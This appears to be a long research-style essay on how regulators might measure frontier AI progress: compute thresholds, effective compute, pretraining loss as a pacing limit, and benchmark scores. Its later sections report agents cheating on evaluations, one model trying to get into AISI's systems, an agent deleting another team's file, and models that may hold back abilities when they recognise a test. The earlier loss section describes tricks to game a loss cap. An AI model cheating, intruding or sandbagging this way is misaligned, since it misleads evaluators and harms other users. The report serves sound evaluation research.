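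RL and other work after pretraining break the link between training compute and capability in a different way, by adding operations that improve the model far more than the average operation does. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that such work could improve a model as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute would. Fine-tuning then typically used 1% of pretraining compute, so it would hardly have changed the total.

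Developers have since put much more compute into RL. Suppose the 405-billion-parameter model generated a trillion tokens of attempts at tasks and trained on all of them. Generating each token takes about two operations per parameter and training on it takes six, so the total would be about $3.2 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP. That would add less than a tenth to the compute used in the original training run, however much the model improved. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its index of many benchmarks began rising 90% faster in April 2024, around the time developers turned to RL and to models that reason at length before answering. The timing is consistent with RL being the cause but doesn't prove it.

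Training compute also leaves out inference, the computation a model uses to produce answers. At two operations per parameter for each token, the 405-billion-parameter model would need about $4 \times 10^{14}$ FLOP to write a 500-token reply and $8 \times 10^{18}$ FLOP, 20,000 times as much, to work through ten million tokens as an agent. The model's training compute is $3.8 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP in both cases, so a threshold based on it doesn't reflect the difference.

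Finally, developers can train a small model on the outputs of a large one, a technique called distillation. If the 405-billion-parameter model generated a trillion tokens of examples and a developer used them to train a model with 8 billion parameters, the training would take $4.8 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP and generating the examples would take $8.1 \times 10^{23}$. The EU's recital suggests counting both, but the total would still be less than a tenth of the European threshold. That total excludes the $3.8 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP used to train the large model, although much of the small model's ability comes from the large one.

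### How quickly a fixed threshold drifts

Algorithmic efficiency improves when models need less compute to reach a given level of ability. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* summarises older research, which found that better algorithms were equivalent to doubling the compute budget every nine months, or multiplying it by about 2.5 a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) placed models on a common scale of capability and compared their positions with the compute used to train them. Epoch AI reports that, by this method, the same capability needs about six times less training compute each year.

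At the faster rate, an ability that takes $10^{26}$ FLOP today would take $10^{26} / 6^2$, or about $2.8 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP, in two years. That is little more than a quarter of the compute that triggers even the European rules.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Compute needed after one year | After two years | Time until $10^{25}$ is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times | $4.0 \times 10^{25}$ | $1.6 \times 10^{25}$ | About 30 months |
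| 6 times | $1.7 \times 10^{25}$ | $2.8 \times 10^{24}$ | About 15 months |

The compute used in training runs grew about fourfold a year between 2010 and 2024. If that pace continued alongside a sixfold annual gain in efficiency, the combined effect would equal a 24-fold increase in compute each year, with efficiency contributing about 56% of the growth on a logarithmic scale. *My picture of the present in AI* puts algorithms' share of AI progress at perhaps 60% or 80%.

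These two trends give regulators reasons to move a compute threshold in opposite directions. Because training runs are growing, more and more models cross a fixed threshold. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast that between 103 and 306 models would exceed the EU's threshold by the end of 2028. Epoch AI concludes from similar projections that regulators will have to cope with large numbers of models or keep raising the threshold. But because efficiency is improving, models can reach the level of ability that first worried legislators while staying below the threshold, which is a reason to lower it. Raising the threshold reduces regulators' work but misses more of the dangerous models, and lowering it does the reverse, so no schedule for moving a single threshold solves both problems.

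### Correcting for efficiency

Effective compute is an attempt to fix the drift by adjusting the count for better methods. If efficiency has improved by a factor $g$ each year for $t$ years since some reference date, then

$$C_{\text{effective}} = C \times g^{\,t}$$

With a sixfold yearly gain, a run of $2.8 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP two years after the reference date has an effective compute of $10^{26}$, so a threshold at that level would cover it. Heim and Koessler agree that effective compute is a better proxy for risk than the plain FLOP count, but much harder to measure.

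Nardo's proposal, which corrects for gains in efficiency, would let the effective size of the largest training runs grow by 58% a year. If efficiency rises sixfold a year, the actual compute in those runs would have to fall by about 74% a year to comply. If it rises 2.5-fold, compute would have to fall by about 37% a year. A limit like this depends at least as much on the estimate of efficiency as on the number of operations counted.

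That estimate has to come from measurements of ability, which makes the correction partly circular. Suppose a benchmark score took $10^{26}$ FLOP to reach in the reference year, and a new model reaches it with $2.8 \times 10^{24}$. The new model is about 36 times as efficient, so its effective compute is 36 times its actual compute, or $10^{26}$ FLOP, the same amount the score originally required. The actual compute cancels out of this calculation, and the result is the benchmark score expressed in FLOP. A regulator with the score could set the threshold on it directly. Using pretraining loss instead of benchmarks has the same problem, and also leaves out whatever the model gained from RL.

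A regulator could avoid this circularity by applying one average rate to the whole industry. Developers could still work out their position before training, which is the main advantage of compute. But the average would underestimate any developer with better methods than its rivals, and errors in the rate compound. After three years, an annual rate of 2.5 gives a correction factor of about 16, while a rate of 6 gives 216.

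One rate may not be right even for a single developer. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many new methods help large training runs more than small ones. In an invented example, a mixture of experts improves efficiency by 10% at $10^{20}$ FLOP but fourfold at $10^{25}$. A developer who tested the method on a small model would badly underestimate its effect on a large one.

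Effective compute is more useful inside a company, where researchers can train models with old and new methods and compare how much compute each needs. Anthropic's first safety policy, in 2023, called for new tests of dangerous abilities each time effective compute rose fourfold. An error in the estimate would make such a test early or late, which is far less serious than wrongly deciding that a model needs no testing.

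### The Claude disclosure

On 4 December 2026 Kaplan disclosed that the thresholds had drifted further than most outsiders thought. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took less than $10^{26}$ FLOP to train. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) adds that some of these models advanced the frontier and that many took far less compute than that. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed the same that day and said that outsiders had tended to overestimate the company's training compute.

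The figure includes RL, according to a clarification by McCandlish cited in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a thread on the forum LessWrong. Anthropic therefore didn't get under $10^{26}$ FLOP by leaving out the later stages of training. But "most" allows for exceptions, and Anthropic gave no totals for individual models. In the same thread, Vladimir Nesov points out that the company's strongest models, Fable and Mythos, could be above $10^{26}$ without contradicting the statement. Nesov guesses that Fable 5 took about $3 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP, and that methods developed since would cut this to about $10^{26}$. If so, California's threshold still covers the very strongest models, but only narrowly.

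The disclosure does not put Anthropic outside California's law. A company counts as a frontier developer once it has trained, or started to train, any model above $10^{26}$ FLOPs, and if it is a large developer, the company must then have a safety framework. But the definition of a frontier model depends on each model's compute, so a very capable Claude can fall outside it. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports McCandlish's statement that relying on $10^{26}$ alone had left an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, outside the scope of regulation.

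Kaplan also expects the gap to widen. According to 机器之心, he thinks that as AI makes research more productive, a developer might stay at the frontier without ever exceeding $10^{26}$ FLOP in one run, even with no limit on the pace of its research. A cap on the size of training runs would then barely slow such a developer.

International agreements that relied on finding large clusters of chips would also become less effective. backslashN gives the example of Plan A, a proposal for developers to share new algorithms openly, which assumes that governments are monitoring every cluster big enough to use them dangerously. If a dangerous model needed less compute, a smaller cluster could train it in secret, and the shared algorithms would help whoever ran that cluster.

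Kaplan still calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because developers need huge amounts of it for experiments, artificial data and RL. A model's training run accounts for a shrinking share of the compute a company uses to develop it. This is one reason *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes limiting the share of a company's compute that goes into making AI more capable, whatever the size of any single run.

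Since June 2026, Anthropic has proposed lowering the legal threshold for large developers to $10^{25}$. McCandlish expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because the company believes its training is more efficient and more of its models would come under the rules. This explanation reflects well on Anthropic, but the proposal would still add to the company's obligations. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB*, a California bill introduced on 7 December, AB 1, would make the same reduction.

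California can lower its compute threshold more easily than the EU can, because the revenue test already protects small companies from most of the duties. But if efficiency keeps improving sixfold a year, a tenfold cut would make up for only about 15 months of progress. McCandlish therefore wants regulators to look beyond the size of a training run to what models can do and how much AI is speeding up research.

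## Pretraining loss

Training compute measures the work that goes into pretraining, whereas pretraining loss measures how well the resulting model predicts text. A limit on loss would therefore avoid some of the drift that affects compute thresholds as training becomes more efficient. If a developer finds a way to get equally good predictions with a sixth of the compute, the loss stays the same.

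In November 2026, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki proposed loss as a shared measure for pacing, which means deliberately limiting how fast frontier AI advances. Twelve days later, Kaplan published Anthropic's loss curve as well, along with reasons not to base a limit on loss alone. The dispute is mostly about what happens after pretraining, but loss is also harder to compare between companies than it seems.

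### From probabilities to perplexity

Before each token, a language model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Its loss on that token is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the one that actually came next. A model that was certain and right has a loss of 0, while one that gave the right token a probability of 1% has a loss of 4.6. Cross-entropy loss is the average over a whole text:

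$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}\ln p_i$$

where $T$ is the number of tokens and $p_i$ is the probability the model gave to token $i$. Suppose two invented models read "Paris is in France", with each word as one token:

| Actual token | Probability from model A | Loss of A | Probability from model B | Loss of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | 0.10 | 2.30 | 0.20 | 1.61 |
| is | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
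| in | 0.25 | 1.39 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| France | 0.80 | 0.22 | 0.80 | 0.22 |
| **Average** | | **1.15** | | **0.80** |

Perplexity is $e^L$, where $L$ is the cross-entropy loss, also called log-perplexity. It is 3.16 for model A and 2.24 for model B. Model A was as uncertain, on average, as if it had been choosing between 3.16 equally likely tokens. Researchers can calculate perplexity for any model that predicts the next token, whatever the model's design, but *Measuring a Language Model* notes that it does not apply directly to models such as BERT, which fill in blanks in the middle of a text.

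Loss also measures compression, because a better predictor can store the same text in fewer bits. Dividing the loss by 0.693 (the natural logarithm of 2) converts it into bits per token. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* estimates that specifying one token from GPT-4's vocabulary of roughly 100,000 takes about 16 bits without any knowledge of how common each token is, and about 11 bits with only that knowledge. On OpenAI's internal code, GPT-4 needs about 1.3 bits per token.

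### Why better prediction goes with broader ability

A model can at first lower its pretraining loss by learning spelling, grammar and stock phrases. Further improvement increasingly depends on modeling what the text is about. For example, if a program contains a function followed by a test of its output, a model can give the right number a high probability only by working out what the function does. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) describes most other AI techniques as ways of harnessing the intelligence that comes from training a compressor on a very large body of text.

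OpenAI's GPT-3 was an early demonstration. The essay *scaling hypothesis* recounts that it was more than ten times larger than any earlier neural network and could follow directions and learn new tasks from a few examples. Its predecessor, GPT-2, had learned common language tasks such as summarising, and many people had expected diminishing returns from making it bigger.

*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) provides more systematic evidence. It compared models of different sizes, trained on different amounts of text, and found that those with the same pretraining loss performed equally well on a range of tasks. On some tasks, models did no better than guessing until their loss fell below a particular level. Model size alone would not have revealed this threshold, because a small model trained on more text can match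 a large one trained on less.

It's much harder to predict which ability will appear at which loss. Common strings dominate the average, and the hard parts of a text may contribute little to it. Suppose one token in a thousand requires reasoning, and a new model raises the probability assigned to those tokens from 1% to 90%. The average loss falls by only 0.0045, about an eighteenth of the gap between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. When OpenAI's figures came out, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, remarked that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss.

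### Pachocki's figures and proposal

Pachocki published the loss of OpenAI's base models (models after pretraining but before RL) going back to GPT-3.5. OpenAI measures this loss on a fixed sample of its internal code that it keeps out of the training data. The table converts four of the values into perplexity and into the geometric mean of the probabilities the model assigns to the correct tokens.

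| Model or level | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 2.69 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 2.48 | 40% |
| Model with groundbreaking results in mathematics | about 0.76 | 2.14 | 47% |
| Where Pachocki expects new capabilities | about 0.68–0.70 | 1.97–2.01 | 50–51% |

Pachocki extrapolated the last range from recent progress and does not know what the new capabilities will be. Developers may not be testing for them yet. Pachocki also expects models at that level to recognise more often that they are being tested or trained, and expects current methods of checking their behaviour to work less well. One of the main methods is monitoring the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers.

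The post therefore proposes "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements. Developers would commit not to cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a concrete milestone, such as a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring. They would then agree on the next limit. Pachocki's limits wouldn't require anyone to name the dangerous ability beforehand, as capability thresholds normally do, which is useful if the most important new abilities are ones nobody has thought to test for.

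Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the post the most important thing the company had published in a while. Ajeya Cotra of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, called perplexity a natural metric for many kinds of pacing. Several OpenAI employees soon clarified that the company was not making a specific proposal.

Larsen and colleagues list four difficulties that Pachocki acknowledges. Companies' loss figures are hard to compare, loss is not connected to tests a developer could use to decide what to do, it leaves out advances made after pretraining, and nobody knows how low it can go. There must be a floor, because some of what programmers write is arbitrary, such as variable names, and no amount of intelligence could fully predict it.

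What a given drop in loss means depends on where the floor is. If the floor were 0.60, going from 0.76 to 0.68 would remove half of the avoidable loss. If it were 0.30, the same drop would remove only about a sixth. Equal drops in loss are equal improvements in average prediction, but there is no good reason to treat them as equal improvements in ability.

### The acceleration in 2026

Cotra, Denain and their METR colleague Tom Cunningham fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's data by model release date, leaving out one internal model. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, or 7.1 times as fast. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would take four to five months at the later rate and nearly three years at the earlier one.

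Progress during the slow period was uneven. Loss fell by about 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, within roughly a year, and then almost stopped falling. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out that GPT-5.2 was little better at prediction than GPT-4 had been almost three years earlier. The exception was GPT-4.5, a larger model whose loss was similar to the much later GPT-5.5's. Steady improvement resumed with GPT-5.3. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, welcomes the figures as rare confirmation from a closed lab that pretraining has not plateaued. That is true of 2026, but OpenAI's record a year earlier would have been weak support for it.

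There is a fairly ordinary explanation for this pattern. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) notes that OpenAI had reportedly failed to scale up pretraining for two years. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described Spud, the code name for a model from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. OpenAI could then have put its accumulated ideas and unused computing power into several larger runs. gw estimates that five or six months separated Spud from GPT-6.2, and a very large training run usually takes three or four. gw isn't certain that this happened, but calls it the null hypothesis and criticises METR for leaving it out of its analysis.

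A more worrying explanation is that AI has begun to speed up the research that lowers loss. If the cause is a backlog, loss should fall more slowly once it runs out, whereas faster research could keep loss falling at the new rate or make it fall faster still. Both explanations could be true, and a steep line through a few recent models isn't enough to tell them apart. Loss curves from other developers would help, because a backlog at OpenAI should not bend their curves at the same time.

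Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, worries that the shape of the curve is partly an artefact of the measurement. OpenAI tests its models on code, and recent models have trained more heavily on it, so they might have become better at predicting code without improving as much in general. OpenAI also acknowledges that its test set is small.

Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* provides some evidence against the worry about code. Ivanov measured the losses of open-weight models on three mixtures of text (web pages, code and miscellaneous material), all from after the models' training had ended. The losses on all three correlated strongly, and switching between them barely changed the main result. This makes code a less suspect choice than it might seem, though there could still be a problem with OpenAI's particular sample.

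### Tokens, bytes and private test texts

Developers use different tokenizers, the software that divides text into tokens, and this alone can change the average loss per token. Suppose two models predict a 12,000-byte passage equally well, giving the whole passage the same probability. A byte is roughly one letter or symbol in ordinary English text or code. If one model's tokens average four bytes and the other's average three, the first model divides the passage into 3,000 tokens and the second into 4,000. Their total loss is the same, but the first model's average loss per token is one-third higher.

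| | Longer tokens | Shorter tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Bytes per token | 4 | 3 |
| Tokens in the passage | 3,000 | 4,000 |
| Total loss | 2,700 | 2,700 |
| Loss per token | 0.90 | 0.675 |
| Loss per byte | 0.225 | 0.225 |

The model with shorter tokens spreads the same total loss over more predictions. Its loss of 0.675 per token would put it past the range where Pachocki expects new capabilities, while the other model would look like GPT-4, even though the two predict the text equally well. Dividing the total loss by the number of bytes instead of the number of tokens corrects for this. Equivalently, the loss per token can be divided by the average number of bytes per token. A limit of 0.70 per token for the model with longer tokens corresponds to 0.175 per byte, or 0.525 per token for the model with shorter tokens.

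The problem affects the two companies most involved in the debate. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, so a limit that ignored this difference would make Anthropic's models look closer to any fixed threshold. OpenAI's employees replied that adjusting for it was easy. Davidmanheim accepts that a limit could include the adjustment, but thinks a good-faith proposal would not have left competitors to explain why they needed it.

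A change of tokenizer could affect OpenAI's own curve as well. From GPT-4o onwards, the company used a tokenizer with a larger vocabulary, which usually means longer tokens. If the new tokens covered 5% more code on average, a model exactly as good as GPT-4 would have a loss of 0.956 per token instead of 0.91. GPT-4o's loss was about 0.904, so a real improvement would have looked like almost no change. If Pachocki's figures don't correct for this, loss fell faster before 2026 than it appears to have, and the acceleration was smaller than sevenfold.

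Even when loss is measured per byte, each company uses its own private test text. Repeated boilerplate is easier to predict than code full of unusual ideas, so the same model could score 0.18 per byte on one company's code and 0.24 on another's. A company's models may also have trained on a lot of code in the same house style as the test files, even if those files were kept out of training. Kaplan therefore compares only the shapes of the Anthropic and OpenAI curves, not their heights.

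Larsen and colleagues think a reasonable third party could easily make a shared test set. The set would have to be secret or newer than the models' training data, and the tester would need access to base models, which the leading companies do not normally release. Companies could remove these practical obstacles if they wanted to.

Differences in training data are harder to correct for. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with every combination of yearly methods and public datasets from 2019 to 2025. They compared the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks rather than by loss on a fixed text, because a model trained on similar text would have an advantage. Better data had made training 12 times as efficient, compared with 3.7 times for better model designs and training methods. The experiments were tiny, at about $10^{19}$ FLOP, and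 the results may not hold for the largest models. If they do, most of the progress in pretraining has come from better data, the kind of change that makes loss on a fixed text least reliable as a measure.

### Similar losses and very different abilities

Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool, since it can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. As a limit, though, it misses what RL adds, as the gap between GPT-4o and o3 has already shown. Kaplan sets that pair beside two other OpenAI models, with scores from the AECI, Anthropic's in-house index of many benchmarks:

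| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 predicts text better than any of the other models but scores below o1 and o3, the two models that OpenAI trained with RL to reason at length. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet have nearly equal losses but score 130, 133 and 140.

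Lower pretraining loss still seems to have helped. GPT-4.5 scored ten points higher than GPT-4o, and this comparison is a fairer test of loss because neither model had the long-reasoning training of o1 and o3. Loss ranks models reasonably well when their training after pretraining is similar, but it fails when developers change that later training, as they have done repeatedly since 2024.

Ivanov estimates how much progress a cap on loss would not affect. The analysis covers 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, with 8 billion to a trillion parameters. Ivanov fitted an equation that uses a model's release date and the loss of its base model, adjusted for the tokenizer, to predict its score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a public index similar to the AECI. The equation accounts for 90% of the variation in scores.

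At a fixed loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year. The best open-weight models improved by 13.3 points a year over the same period, so about 52% of the pace (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%) remained without better pretraining. If the result carries over to the leading closed models, which Ivanov considers far from certain, a cap on loss could at most halve the speed of progress. The estimate also comes from a period without a cap, when developers could work on either stage. Under a cap, they would presumably put more into RL, and progress at a fixed loss might be faster.

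Pachocki would probably reply that RL draws out ability that pretraining has already created, so better pretraining remains the main source of surprising new capabilities. On this view, gains from RL at a fixed loss should eventually stop. OpenAI's breakthroughs in mathematics, which came from a model with a loss of about 0.76, fit that account, but the company's RL had also improved by then. Larsen and colleagues, by contrast, think it plausible that existing base models are already good enough for RL alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher, which could then help build still stronger AI under the same cap. The evidence doesn't settle which view is right, so it's unclear whether a cap on loss would gradually slow AI progress or hardly slow it at all.

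### Getting round a limit on loss

Kaplan also objects that developers could deliberately make loss worse through the way they set up training or format the test, while barely reducing the model's usefulness. The model that never writes the letter Z is an extreme example, since its loss becomes infinite the first time a Z appears in the test. A less obvious method would be to make the model assign 10% of its probability at every step to a token that never occurs. The other tokens would keep their relative probabilities, but the loss would rise by $-\ln(0.9)$, or about 0.105. A model with a true loss of 0.70 would then score 0.805, and the developer could undo the change afterwards with a line of code.

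Larsen and colleagues expect competent auditors to catch tricks this obvious. Auditors could read the training code and data, and could train the model a little more to bring out any ability the developer had hidden. They would struggle to say whether some other choices counted as cheating, because a developer might have honest reasons to train a model to predict several tokens at once or to fill in blanks instead of continuing a text, or to use data that happens to make the model worse at predicting the test set.

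Davidmanheim thinks loss may still be harder to manipulate than the alternatives, although anyone who wanted to sabotage their own score on a particular dataset could easily do so. Larsen and colleagues think a concrete number leaves less room for argument than a promise to write a convincing safety case. They also expect the first version of a standard to have loopholes that later versions would close.

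Kaplan's last objection is that developers would turn to RL under a cap, and RL could be the more dangerous way to make models stronger. A model rewarded for results can learn to get them in ways its developers did not intend. According to Lorica, Anthropic also worries that developers could spend the time under a cap looking for better training methods. Larsen and colleagues share this concern. The unused methods would pile up, and rivals could steal them. A company could also quickly return to something close to its original path if it left the agreement or the limit were relaxed.

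They still support a cap, provided that a reasonable third party judges compliance. Most ways of slowing AI create some kind of backlog. For example, companies that moved computing power away from making models more capable could later move it back. A backlog does net harm only if the faster progress afterwards outweighs the time gained, and developers might lift the limits gradually or never lift them. They see the gap left by RL as a reason to add other limits, including one on research into pretraining methods, rather than to reject this one. Kaplan also wants several measures instead of loss alone.

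Another critic, Zach Stein-Perlman, would not start from loss. Replying to Davidmanheim, Stein-Perlman argues that pacing should restrict AI research itself, and prefers caps on compute or delays before developers use new models. Stein-Perlman also doubts the condition for lifting Pachocki's limits, which is a milestone in monitoring. The milestone would have to provide strong evidence that it is safe to go on to the next limit, and Stein-Perlman argues that nobody currently has a way to get that evidence, even if going on were safe.

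## Scores on single benchmarks

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for marking the answers. Because it tests the finished model, its scores reflect what the model learned from RL, which pretraining loss misses. Benchmark scores measure ability more directly than compute or loss does, but each benchmark covers a limited range of difficulty, and leading models can now go from the bottom of that range to the top within months.

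### From answers to a percentage

Testers give a model every question, compare its answers with reference answers, and report the percentage it got right. A program can mark numerical answers and code, and another language model often marks free text. The score has a margin of error, like the result of an opinion poll. On a test of 100 questions, a score of 50% could easily be ten points off in either direction, so a five-point lead is weak evidence that one model is better than another.

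Scores can't go below 0% or above 100%, but ability has no such limits. A child who learns to count, then to multiply, then to solve simple equations would score zero on a calculus exam at every stage. Two mathematicians could both score 100% on it, even if one is far better than the other. On a multiple-choice test with four options, guessing gives about 25%, so testers can learn almost nothing from the lower part of the scale.

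Mistakes in a benchmark's reference answers lower the score a model can reach by answering correctly. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) closely reviewed 99 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very hard academic questions, and found 16 with reference answers that were wrong or physically impossible. A physicist who answered every question correctly would score only about 84% on those 99 questions. A higher score would be a bad sign, because the model would have to match some of the wrong answers.

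Saturation is the point at which models score too high on a test for it to distinguish between them. A benchmark is therefore most useful as an indicator when scores are between its floor and saturation.

### The short life of ARC-AGI-3

The ARC-AGI benchmarks, devised by the researcher François Chollet, use visual puzzles that need little prior knowledge. ARC Prize (2026) released the third, ARC-AGI-3, on 25 March. It consists of simple games on a coloured grid. The player gets no instructions and must work out the rules and the aim by trying moves. The Decoder reported at the launch that people had solved all 135 games, while every leading model scored below 1%.

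The later scores in the table come from The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*, The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*.

| Month in 2026 | Model | Score with ARC Prize's standard software | Score with an adapter for the developer's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.37% | – |
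| May | GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 | Below 1% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |

With the adapter, the benchmark went from near zero to saturation in less than six months. In May the scores had not moved, and four months later the test was nearly saturated. The first ARC-AGI had lasted from 2019 to 2024. ARC-AGI-2 appeared in March 2025, and the best competition entry that year scored 24%, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). By early 2026 GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 54.2%, according to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), and in December the winning competition entry scored 91.25%. The organisers are already working on a fourth version.

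The difference between the two columns comes from the software that connects the model to the game. ARC Prize's standard version lets a model carry forward notes it chooses to keep. The adapter also preserves the model's reasoning from one move to the next and condenses long histories. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes how such a software change affected GPT-5.6 Sol's scores while the model itself stayed the same.

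This software can also change the ranking. Claude Fable 5.2 beats GPT-6.2 Astra by 11 points on the standard version, but GPT-6.2 Astra gets a perfect score with its adapter. ARC Prize has good reason to keep a standard version, which treats every developer alike. But for a capability threshold, the higher score is usually more relevant, because anyone who wants to use the model for something dangerous can also use better software.

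### Contamination and tuning to the test

A benchmark is contaminated when its questions or answers are in a model's training data. The model may reproduce an answer that it could not have worked out. Benchmark designers try to prevent this by keeping questions private, but the technical report *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) explains why that may not be enough. A developer can have a model generate and solve puzzles similar to the public ones, check the solutions with a program, and train on the reasoning that worked. After millions of such puzzles, the private questions are no longer really new to the model.

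According to the report, this appears to have happened with the first two ARC-AGI tests, deliberately or not. The evidence includes a passage in which Gemini 3 reasoned that 3 meant green and 6 meant magenta. ARC-AGI uses this colour code, but the prompt mentioned neither the code nor the test's name.

Developers can also build a whole system around one test. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, describes a competition entry that ran an open model without internet access and scored 87.22% on ARC-AGI-2 and 75.56% on ARC-AGI-3 on the public leaderboards. It combined many design and training choices, including reinforcement learning on records of the agents' own attempts. This is legitimate engineering, and the system can solve the puzzles, but its score is weaker evidence about other tasks than the same score from a model not prepared for the test.

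An even clearer case is a model with 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, that scored 35.69% on ARC-AGI-2's public leaderboard, according to Faisal. GPT-3 had more than 2,000 times as many parameters. The small model's score is higher than the winning score in the 2025 competition, which used different questions, but nobody would consider the model more capable in general.

### Cheating

An agent can also cheat during the test. In one form of cheating, which the US standards agency NIST calls "solution contamination", the agent solves a task using information that the testers did not mean it to have. For example, an agent asked to fix a software bug might find the fix that programmers have already published.

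The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) looked for cheating in its hacking tests, where a model has to find a hidden string of letters and numbers without breaking certain rules. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model it checked sometimes tried to cheat. 茄子 (2026), in *最新安全评估报告*, gives rates ranging from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. AISI treats them as minimums because its monitor may miss some attempts. In one test that a configuration error had made impossible to solve, the model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's own systems.

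Rates vary much more in the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a December 2026 comparison of 20 models by the security company Gray Swan. It measures the share of runs in which an agent cheats on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes one agent that had to free up space in shared file storage and deleted a large file another team was still using. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) puts Claude Fable 5.2 at 4.1% and Grok 4.7 at 50.9%.

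Gray Swan's rates do not show how much cheating has inflated any particular benchmark score, since that depends on how easy the benchmark is to cheat on and whether the testers notice. But differences this large could easily reverse a ranking. Suppose model A honestly solves 50% of a test and never cheats, while model B honestly solves 40% and gets away with cheating on a third of the rest. Model B scores 60% and appears stronger. Scores are otherwise most useful for ranking models, so this is a serious problem for anyone who uses them to judge whether a model has crossed a threshold.

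AISI's remedy is to read the records of test runs before publishing a result. That takes time, and cheating can still spoil a test completely. Such cheating significantly affected METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI also found that asking a model whether it had cheated was an unreliable way to find out, and that models often cheated without mentioning it in their written reasoning.

Contamination and cheating usually make scores too high, but a model that recognises a test could score too low by holding back abilities it would use elsewhere. This error is more dangerous when watching for a capability threshold, because a low score suggests that the threshold is still far off.

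### One success or sixteen in a row

Even an accurate score on new questions is an average, which may be the wrong number to compare with a threshold. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, such as counting how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 groups of four close variants. The researchers asked each model each question six times and calculated how often a model would answer all four variants in a group correctly on four tries each, 16 correct answers in total.

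| Model | Right on a single try | At least one of 16 right | All 16 right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 100% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 100% | 80.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 99.3% | 63.0% |

The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try, but averaged 86% when all 16 answers had to be right. Small differences between models also grew. Claude Opus 5.5 trailed GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 points on a single try and by 29.4 points when all 16 had to be right.

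If a model had a 97% chance of being right each time, independently of its other answers, it would answer correctly 16 times in a row only 61% of the time ($0.97^{16} \approx 0.61$). The best models do much better because their mistakes are concentrated in a few questions. On average across the 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions a model never got right and half from questions it sometimes got right.

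Kelly and colleagues chose questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong, so models probably fail less often in everyday use. People working alone and without tools answered 91% of the original questions correctly, but nobody tested whether they could get 16 in a row right.

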